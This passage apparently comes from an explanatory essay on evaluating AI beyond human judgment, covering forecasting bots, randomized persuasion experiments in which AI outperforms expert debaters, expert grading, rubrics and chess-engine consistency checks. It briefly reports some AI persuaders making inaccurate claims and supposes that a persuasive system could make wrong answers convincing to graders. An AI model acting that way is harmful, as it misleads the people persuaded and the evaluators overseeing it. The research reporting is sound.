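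Some developers point to profits instead. Hindustan Times reports that one of the people behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. No judge could have inflated that outcome, but people whose bots lost money are less likely to tell a journalist. A profit also shows only that the bot was better than whoever bet against it. Astral Codex Ten points out that a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person may need hours to find and analyse one. A bot could therefore make much more money than a top forecaster without being more accurate on any given question.

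### How much error can anyone remove?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple automated tools. Astral Codex Ten quotes their argument that computers could go far beyond humans in chess because human limitations there are so severe, but that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from inherent randomness. They think that forecasting and persuasion are such tasks and that "human performance is essentially near that limit".

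A forecaster's expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true chance of the event. Even a perfect forecaster can't remove the first term, so better forecasting can reduce only the second, which is the forecaster's own error. If trained people are typically off by ten percentage points, the most any system can gain on them is about 0.01 per question. This limit depends on how large their errors are, which nobody can measure directly because the true chance of a one-off event such as an election is never observed.

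How much error is irreducible also depends on what the forecaster knows. For instance, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's election board, so it was much less uncertain about the results than somebody who couldn't read them. A system could therefore reduce errors that look irreducible to people if it reads far more than any person does. However, many forecasters now use AI for their own research, so human forecasts may improve as well. That also makes human performance harder to define, since their tools may be much better than the simple ones Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

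Research shows that most people are not close to the limit of how well events can be forecast. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. We don't know whether somebody could do equally well 600 days ahead. Chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts useless after about 15 days, but nobody has found a comparable figure for politics.

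The recent results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but so far they would look the same if it were wrong, because bots that stop improving at the human level and bots that are about to pass it both score close to zero against professionals. The bot team gained about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by summer. That slowdown doesn't establish a plateau, because given the uncertainty in both results, the true change between spring and summer could be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 8.

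Astral Codex Ten expects the answer to be clear within two years. A large and lasting lead for bots would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it would show that trained people had been making avoidable errors. A long plateau would support the prediction less conclusively, since bots could stop improving for other reasons. The post also suggests that a plateau in forecasting would make Narayanan and Kapoor more likely to be right about persuasion and research. This seems doubtful, because the randomness of elections limits how well anyone can predict them but not how persuasive a message can be. Researchers have to measure persuasiveness with experiments on persuasion.

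### Where the event gives no verdict

The comparisons with professionals and the cup all used events a few months away, but many important questions are about events decades away. Astral Codex Ten asked a bot by the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The bot answered 7%, Preseen's bot answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can check before 2040.

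Forecasters could instead earn trust through their record on shorter-term questions, but only if skill at short-term forecasts carries over to long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 superforecasters and subject experts who made forecasts in 2022 about long-term dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the shorter-term questions were known, and the two groups had done about equally well on them. Their short-term records therefore give us little reason to trust one group over the other about the long term.

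Forecasters with a good record in other fields may not be as accurate about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems that year. Some experts consider this a single error that affected many forecasts at once, because different AI abilities tend to improve together. If so, dozens of wrong forecasts are little more evidence of poor forecasting than one would be. Others think the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly for AI. Deciding between these explanations will take several more years of results.

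Forecasts of rare catastrophes are even harder to check. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a nuclear war at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. A century without such a war has a 37% chance if the first is right and a 90% chance if the second is right, so it would favour the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1. A nuclear war in the first year would favour the first by ten to one, but some catastrophes would leave nobody alive to score the forecasts. Forecasters who say 0% every year will have a perfect Brier score until a catastrophe happens.

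Forecasts on conditional questions often can't be scored. A question such as "If the government bans petrol cars, will car sales fall?" has an answer only if the ban happens. Otherwise, evaluators discard the forecast, just as prediction markets refund the bets. If each condition has a 5% chance of coming true, evaluators need about 16,000 questions to score 800 forecasts. Those 800 would all be cases in which an unlikely condition came true, and forecasters may be better or worse at these than at the rest. Evaluators can still check whether the discarded forecasts contradict each other, but not whether they were accurate.

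Good ordinary forecasts don't guarantee good conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts consulted for the blog thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions and were working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

Even when a condition comes true, researchers can see only what happened next, not whether the condition caused it, which limits what they can learn about policy from conditional markets. The Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build up a civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how each choice turns out. They should then be able to measure how much accuracy AI forecasters lose when they move from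 ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. The loss could be larger or smaller in real politics, because a game has fixed rules and far fewer ways for one event to affect another.

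## Persuasion, measured by randomized experiments

Researchers can measure how persuasive an argument is by asking people how good they think it is, which makes the result a matter of judgment. They can also choose at random who hears the argument, then compare what those who heard it and those who didn't believe or do afterwards. This gives an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the argument.

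Even professionals are bad at predicting which messages persuade, so it matters whether persuasion is judged by ratings or by outcomes. In a study described in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages no better than members of the public did. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, neither group did much better than chance.

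Ratings do contain some information. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. But *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) objects that a correlation between individuals' scores can't show which of two messages works better. Suppose keen readers rate leaflet A 8 out of 10 and leaflet B 7, while sceptics rate them 4 and 3. Leaflet A moves the keen readers' opinions by 4 points and the sceptics' by none, while leaflet B moves the keen readers' by 6 and the sceptics' by 2. People who give higher ratings change their opinions more on average, so the correlation is positive. But both groups rate A higher, even though B changes their opinions more.

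### How the experiment works

A randomized experiment that compares an AI system with human persuaders has five steps:

1. Each participant rates a claim, such as that Britain should raise the state pension age, from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree).
2. A computer randomly assigns the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group.
3. The participant has a conversation. In the control group, it is about something unrelated.
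4. The participant rates the claim again.
5. The researchers compare the groups' average ratings.

Suppose every group starts at an average of 40. Afterwards, the AI group averages 53, the human group 48 and the control group 41. The AI's effect is 53 − 41 = 12 points, the human persuaders' effect is 7, and the AI's lead is 5. The control group is necessary because people may change their answers for other reasons, such as having thought more about the topic after the first question.

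Random assignment makes the comparison fair even without the first rating, but that rating makes it much more precise. If the final ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers need about 565 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Adjusting for the first rating multiplies that number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between people's first and second ratings. With r = 0.9, about 107 people per group are enough.

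This check works even when a system is more persuasive than any judge, because participants report only their own opinions and don't need to know what changed them. The scale can also measure larger changes in opinion than humans produce, but only up to a limit, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points. Stated opinions are a proxy for belief, since a participant might claim to agree out of politeness.

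### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, used this design to compare AI systems with people who argue competitively or professionally. Their four experiments, run from October 2025 to May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information.

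The table shows how far each group of people shifted attitudes compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
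| 19 professional canvassers | Questions a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | Eight paid hours of research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The human opponents were strong and had good reasons to try. The tournament had 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten questions themselves, and the best could win £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

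The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 13 points, more than 1.5 times as much as the debaters did before coaching. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already near the limit in persuasion, at least for text conversations with strangers. The AI systems' lead was larger among participants who initially leaned against the claim than among those who leaned towards it, who perhaps had less room to shift further towards it.

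Group averages could hide a few people who are better than the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. An exceptional persuader could be better than these estimates suggest, because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person precisely, and the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI average, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as good as the AI.

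An earlier experiment by another team had a less decisive result. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* (2025) reports that GPT-4, a much older model, was about as persuasive as people in online debates. When it had basic facts about its opponents, such as their age and employment, it was more persuasive than human debaters about 64% of the time. Participants recognised the AI in three out of four cases, and they agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI. The two studies used different models and formats, so neither is a replication of the other.

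### What happened at human speed

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may not have helped.

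Limiting the AI's speed and message length made much more difference. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294. The researchers made some AI persuaders write about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each message. The difference between these AI persuaders and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is good evidence that the two were about equally persuasive, because the interval is narrow compared with effects of nearly 10 points.

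Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can deliver. The restrictions cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is plausible, but the restrictions changed length, speed and the number of facts together, so we can't tell how much each mattered. The experiment's rules may also have slowed people down, since nobody could copy and paste, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers would be faster.

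The AI is therefore the better persuader only if speed counts as part of the skill. A campaign has no reason to slow down its chatbot, so it should care about the full-speed result. The tie may be a better guide to spoken conversation, where neither side can deliver 300 words at once, though nobody tested that here.

None of these scores measures whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, based on a Bloomberg column, describes a 2025 study of 19 models in which asking one OpenAI model to give a lot of information reduced the accuracy of its claims from 78% to 62%. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. To know whether an AI informs people, an evaluator has to check its claims separately.

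### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments, with 14,779 people, in which AI models asked participants to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

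The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The second experiment gives clearer evidence. Supplying information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An AI that is better at changing opinions may therefore not be better at getting people to act.

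In the fourth experiment against human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the June version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 17.2 pence per person over the control group, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4 pence. In the November revision, the increases are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a ratio of slightly more than three.

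The ratio is very uncertain because, in the June version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 pence. The true ratio could be under two or far above three. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence is better established, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. Canvassers normally ask for donations in person, so a text chat may not have let them use their face-to-face skills.

### Why a debate won on ratings is a different result

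*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings to measure performance. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the human debaters on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

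The win rate corresponds to 256 of 500 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 47% to 56%. It is probably wider, because people who rate the same debate tend to agree. So the result doesn't show whether the model was slightly better or slightly worse than its opponents.

More precise ratings still wouldn't measure how far the model can change people's minds. Suppose it argues for a sugar tax against a human opponent. Whether both argue superbly or both argue badly, the audience may not change its mind, and the model will win about half of such debates. In the randomized experiments, though, nobody argued the other side, so their results are a poor guide to an election, in which voters hear from both campaigns. A debate is closer to that situation.

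Belluzzo and colleagues also recorded the raters' own opinions before and after each debate. These tended to move towards the side the rater had chosen as the winner. Perhaps raters voted for whoever had persuaded them, or perhaps they adjusted their opinions to fit their verdicts. The study had no control group, so its results fit both explanations.

We can't attribute the whole difference between a near-draw and a clear AI lead to the scoring method, because Llama 3.1 is also older than most of the models in the other experiments. Ratings and outcomes agreed in the two experiments with written charity appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), where appeals by language models raised more money and received higher ratings for persuasiveness than appeals by people. To see how often ratings and outcomes disagree about AI, researchers would have to measure both for the same conversations,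 with many different systems.

### Beyond one paid conversation

Most of the change in opinion fades. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no remaining effect on donations after four and a half months. Human persuaders' effects had also faded considerably. They had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't.

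The participants were also paid about £12 an hour for their attention, whereas voters can ignore a chatbot, and most do. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over 3 million text messages during the 2026 campaign and got over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages. If each message went to a different person and each conversation shifted an opinion by 13 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be about 0.15 points. The firm's figures don't show whether it persuaded anyone. A campaign could find out by randomly choosing which voters to text and later surveying both groups, including the people who never replied.

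No participant in these experiments talked with the same AI about the same question for months. Repeated conversations might make the effects last or add up, but they might also make people bored or suspicious. The human persuaders were all strangers to the participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

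The data and code are public, so other researchers can rerun the statistical analysis, but they can read only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't share the rest, partly because transcripts often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. An independent team would have to run new conversations to check how the AI systems persuaded people.

The experiments also didn't test whether an AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, and a donor may be glad to have done it. Researchers can't ethically test whether an AI can talk people into sending their real savings to a swindler. They could give participants £20 and a secret code, tell them they will lose the money if they reveal the code, and have an AI try to get the code. But people may guard £20 they were just given less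 carefully than their own savings, so even a high success rate would be hard to apply to real fraud.

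## Grading by experts, and how far above themselves they can see

Researchers can measure persuasion without asking anyone to judge the argument, but no similar test exists for a legal memo, an audit plan or the reading of a new X-ray. Evaluators usually ask experts to grade such work. The value of the grades depends on how skilled the experts are and whether they can recognise work better than their own.

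### When experts deserve trust

Two psychologists who had studied expertise from opposite sides tried to work out when it is real. Gary Klein had observed fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, while Daniel Kahneman had collected cases in which experienced professionals were confident and wrong. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reported that they had expected to disagree and mostly didn't. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

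- The environment is regular enough that signs people could notice reliably indicate what will happen.
- People can learn these signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

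Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had earlier compared whole professions. He found real skill in groups such as livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at only some of their tasks. For example, an auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An evaluator recruiting graders should therefore ask about their record on the particular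 task. Graders' confidence is a poor guide, since people can't easily tell their correct intuitions from their faulty ones.

These findings are about quick judgments. A grader with an hour to check the figures in a report can correct some of her first impressions, but she still needs to have learned what a good report looks like.

Simple rules can match or beat experts in noisy environments. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgment with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's verdicts and applied it to new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician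 it imitated, because it weighed the evidence the same way every time. Goldberg could discover this only because he had independent diagnoses. If he had graded against each clinician's own verdicts, the clinician would have scored 100% and the formula less.

Grandmasters meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but they still could not grade the moves of stronger engines. The conditions help an evaluator find skilled experts, but don't establish that those experts can judge something more skilled than they are. Sometimes they can, as when Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find alone but recognised as right when someone led them through the position. Kahneman and Klein compare this to a puzzle that asks for a word associated with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people think of "sky" quickly, but everyone who hears it can see that it fits.

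Experts can therefore recognize an answer that is somewhat better than their own when it comes with reasons they can follow. This is less reassuring when the system giving the reasons is very persuasive, because it may be able to make a wrong answer sound equally convincing.

### A system that is better than its answer key

Suppose a panel of experts answers a set of yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. An evaluator who has no better source uses the panel's verdicts as the answer key. A system agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong. If the system is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the panel's, it agrees with the key on

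0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of the questions. A perfect system agrees on 90%, because it disagrees whenever the panel is wrong. A person who makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel agrees on 100%.

| Who answers | Truly right | Score against the panel |
|---|---|---|
| System with independent errors | 90% | 82% |
| Better system with independent errors | 95% | 86% |
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% |
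| Person who shares half of the panel's mistakes | 90% | 90% |
| Person who shares all of the panel's mistakes | 90% | 100% |

Among the systems in the table, the better one always scores higher. If a system's errors are independent of the panel's, its score is 10% plus 0.8 times its true accuracy, so an evaluator who knew how often the panel was wrong could calculate that accuracy. Comparing systems with people is much less reliable, because experts who trained at the same schools and read the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes, and the key marks those shared mistakes as correct. A perfect system scores the same as a person who is wrong a tenth of the time and shares half of the panel's errors.

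The evaluator can solve this if he has a way to find the true answers, even a slow or expensive one. He needs to use it only on questions where the system and the panel disagree, because when they give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, which doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. On 1,000 questions, the system, which is right 95% of the time, disagrees with the panel, which is right 90% of the time, on about 140. The system is right on 95 of these and the panel on 45, and the difference of 50 questions equals the system's lead of five percentage points.

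### Cancers that no radiologist can see

Manheim gives a medical example of the problem. Evaluators test diagnostic systems on scans that experts have already labelled. Suppose a system learns to detect a cancer so early that no human can see it on the scan. The experts will have labelled that scan healthy, so the system seems to have made a mistake.

For example, a set of 10,000 scans might include 50 cancers that radiologists can see and 20 that they can't. The system flags all 70 and nothing else. If it is graded against the radiologists' labels, 20 of its flags count as false alarms, while a radiologist who flags only the 50 visible cancers gets a perfect score. A year later, doctors can diagnose the other 20, which shows that the system made no mistakes and the radiologists missed 29% of the cancers.

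Later diagnoses can show whether the system was right, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would bother to check. Checking need not take long, because a hospital could run the system on scans from several years ago and look up which patients later developed cancer, as long as the developer hadn't trained the system on those records. Some of these cancers will have started after the scan, so the hospital should compare patients the system flagged with similar patients it didn't. If the system isn't detecting anything real, both groups should develop cancer equally often.

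Old scans also avoid a problem that arises once doctors act on the system's warnings. If they treat a patient early and no cancer appears, the treatment may have worked, or there may never have been anything to treat. A tissue sample can sometimes show which, if doctors know where to take it.

Advice on treatment is harder to check than diagnosis. Manheim imagines a system that recommends a drug doctors believe is wrong for the patient, but that would work better. The doctors would refuse to prescribe it, so there would be no outcome to examine. A randomized trial could show who was right, but doctors would have to give some patients a treatment they expected to do harm. The trial would probably need other evidence first, such as an explanation that specialists could check or good results in patients for whom nothing else had worked.

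### Certifying a model without the true answers

Sometimes nobody can look up the correct answer, even later. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, by Qiongkai Xu and colleagues, shows that evaluators can still learn something about people's accuracy from how often those people disagree with each other. The paper covers classification, in which a person or model sorts items into a few categories.

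If two annotators give different labels to the same item, at least one of them is wrong, so people who often disagree can't all be very accurate. More precisely, suppose that two annotators are each right with probability p, and that one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right. Then both are right at least p² of the time, and whenever both are right they agree. Their rate of agreement is therefore at least p², which gives

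average accuracy of the annotators ≤ √(average agreement between two annotators).

For the model, the paper needs a number that its accuracy can't fall below. It uses the model's agreement with the annotators' combined label, such as the majority vote:

accuracy of the model ≥ agreement of the model with the combined label.

This holds if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than to repeat the annotators' mistake. If the lower limit on the model's accuracy is above the upper limit on the annotators' accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

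Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree 68% of the time, and √0.68 is about 82%, so the method gives an upper bound of about 82% on their average accuracy. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, like the panel's verdicts in the earlier example. A system that is right 95% of the time agrees with the majority on about 86% of questions. Since 86% is more than 82%, the method certifies that the system is more accurate than the average person in the group, but it can't certify that the system is more accurate than the majority vote, even though 95% is more than 90%.

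The 82% is guaranteed to be an upper limit only if the annotators are equally accurate. The paper's stricter version drops this requirement by also counting each annotator's perfect agreement with himself. This raises the limit to 89% with only three annotators, and the system in the example fails. The two versions converge as the number of annotators grows.

Xu and colleagues applied both versions to two well-known language tasks. One is judging the sentiment of a text. The other, inference, is deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Three people annotated each sentiment item, and five annotated each inference item.

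| Task | Upper limit for the average annotator | Stricter upper limit | Lower limit for the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, five grades | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentiment, positive or negative | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Inference | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |

On the two easier tasks, the best models of 2020 were above both limits. The paper also calculates how confident an evaluator can be that this result is not an accident of the particular test items. Using the looser limit, it gets 62% for sentiment, with 1,821 items, and 99.99% for inference, with 10,000. With the stricter limit, the same calculation gives about 70% for inference and no useful guarantee for sentiment.

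Even the result on inference is weaker than "superhuman" suggests, because it compares the model with the average annotator in a pool of crowdworkers. An evaluator could instead recruit the best experts in a field, and the method would then compare the model with the average expert in that group.

The assumption that models don't copy human mistakes is also doubtful. Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on 100 images for each of two simple tasks, in which ten annotators named the most common colour or shape. The assumptions held there, but people who miscount coloured shapes mostly make different careless mistakes. A sentiment model learns from labels by people much like those who labelled the test. If both groups regularly mistake sarcasm for praise, the model may learn to do the same, and the method counts that agreement as accuracy. In the extreme case of a person who shares all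 of the panel's mistakes, his 100% agreement would count as proof, by the paper's formula, that he is always right.

The paper therefore advises evaluators to collect a few true labels and test the assumptions. That is good advice for medical scans, where a biopsy can supply the labels, but it is less clear what a true label would be for the sentiment of an ambivalent film review.

The method also could not certify the system that detects invisible cancers. Radiologists who all miss the same cancers agree with each other, so their disagreements would not reveal these mistakes. The upper limit on their accuracy would stay high, while the system's agreement with them would fall each time it found a cancer they had missed.

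### Blind comparison with an expert's work

For longer pieces of work, graders can compare a system's version with a professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's best-known test of this kind, which covers 44 occupations. A professional writes a task based on real work and spends an average of seven hours producing the finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. The AI system gets the same request and files. Another expert in the occupation then sees both results without labels and judges whether one is better or they are equally good. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

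Unlike a panel's answer key, this method can credit a system for outperforming the professional, as long as the grader recognises the better work. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons on the 220 public tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists much higher figures for 2026: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Counting ties together with wins can make a system look better than it is. A model that won 15% of the comparisons, lost 15% and tied the rest would score 85%, although it was no better than the professionals. To show that a model is better, an evaluator should report wins and losses separately.

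The graders' disagreements also limit what the scores can show. In the 2025 study, two human experts agreed 71% of the time. If there is a correct verdict on each comparison and the graders are equally good at finding it, Xu and colleagues' formula implies that each is right at most √0.71, or 84%, of the time. A model whose work was better on every task would then win at most about 84% of its comparisons. This limit would presumably be higher for a model far better than the professionals, because experts presumably agree more when one version is obviously better, and models in 2025 were close to the human level. Still, models with very different leads over the professionals could all score in the eighties.

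Experts also disagree outside office work. Software maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged, and peer reviewers often disagree about the same paper. Using more graders per comparison would average out some of the noise, but not any preferences the graders share.

Presentation seems to be one such preference. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When they told GPT-5 to check its work and its formatting more carefully, and made some technical changes, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients care about layout, so this is a real improvement, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model's financial analysis is superhuman would need to separate the quality of the analysis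 from its presentation.

The comparisons were not completely blind either. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who suspects a document came from an AI may judge it more harshly or more generously.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a model instead. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used a small Gemini model as the judge. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%, and three AI judges agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for agreement with experts runs from about 55% to 84%. A larger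 sample would narrow this range, but it would still measure only how often the judge agrees with experts.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their method has no upper limit, because evaluators can replace the professional's work with a stronger model's and continue. Chess programmers do the same when they let engines play each other. Artificial Analysis (2026) has adapted GDPval in this way and gives models Elo ratings. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it should win about 44% of comparisons between them. Astra had done better than Sol on other tests of office work. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so perhaps Astra's work was less thorough, or perhaps the judge prefers the kind of work that takes longer.

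In chess, the results would show which of these explanations is right, because the rules determine who wins and a weaker engine loses games. Here, each result is a judge's opinion, so a ranking built from such results can only extend as far as the judge can tell good work from better work.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the question of which answer is better with a list of smaller questions. Suppose a tenant asks whether she can end her lease early. A lawyer might write criteria such as "gives the correct notice period", "points out that clause 12 contradicts clause 4" and "doesn't invent a fee". A grader who could not have written the answer can check each criterion in a minute, and two graders are more likely to agree on the criteria than on the overall quality of the advice.

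GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, is a recent example. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%. Requiring every criterion to be met produces lower scores than counting criteria individually. If a task had ten criteria and a system met each of them independently 89% of the time, it would meet all ten on 31% of attempts. The rule makes sense when one mistake, such as a wrong notice period, ruins the work. It also leaves plenty of room for scores to rise.

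However, a rubric covers only the qualities its writers thought of. An answer that meets every criterion gets full marks, and so does one that also contains a brilliant idea. In a blind comparison, the second answer would win if the grader understood the idea.

A mistaken criterion does more damage, because it penalises systems for being right. In 1980, most doctors believed that stress and too much acid caused stomach ulcers. A rubric from that year would have required advice about both, and might have taken away points for recommending antibiotics. Researchers later found that bacteria cause many ulcers and that antibiotics can cure them. Evaluators can reduce the risk by having experts read any answer that fails a criterion but argues against it, and by revising the rubric when the argument is good.

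### Looking for contradictions

Fluri and colleagues tried their consistency checks, which look for answers that can't all be right, on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions. For chess, they tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A beginner can understand the checks. If a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change its value. The value should also stay about the same after the engine's recommended move, since the rating is already based on best play.

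Leela was usually consistent, but not always. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating of the position by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of 200,000 positions, or about 180. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. Once Black had made the move, Leela put the chance at 0%.

If one position gets two different values, at least one of them is wrong by half the difference or more, which here is 34 percentage points. Giving Leela eight times as much search made failures three to six times rarer. But a program that looked for positions that would cause failures found up to nine times as many serious ones as random sampling did. As systems improve, evaluators may find the remaining contradictions only by searching for them this way.

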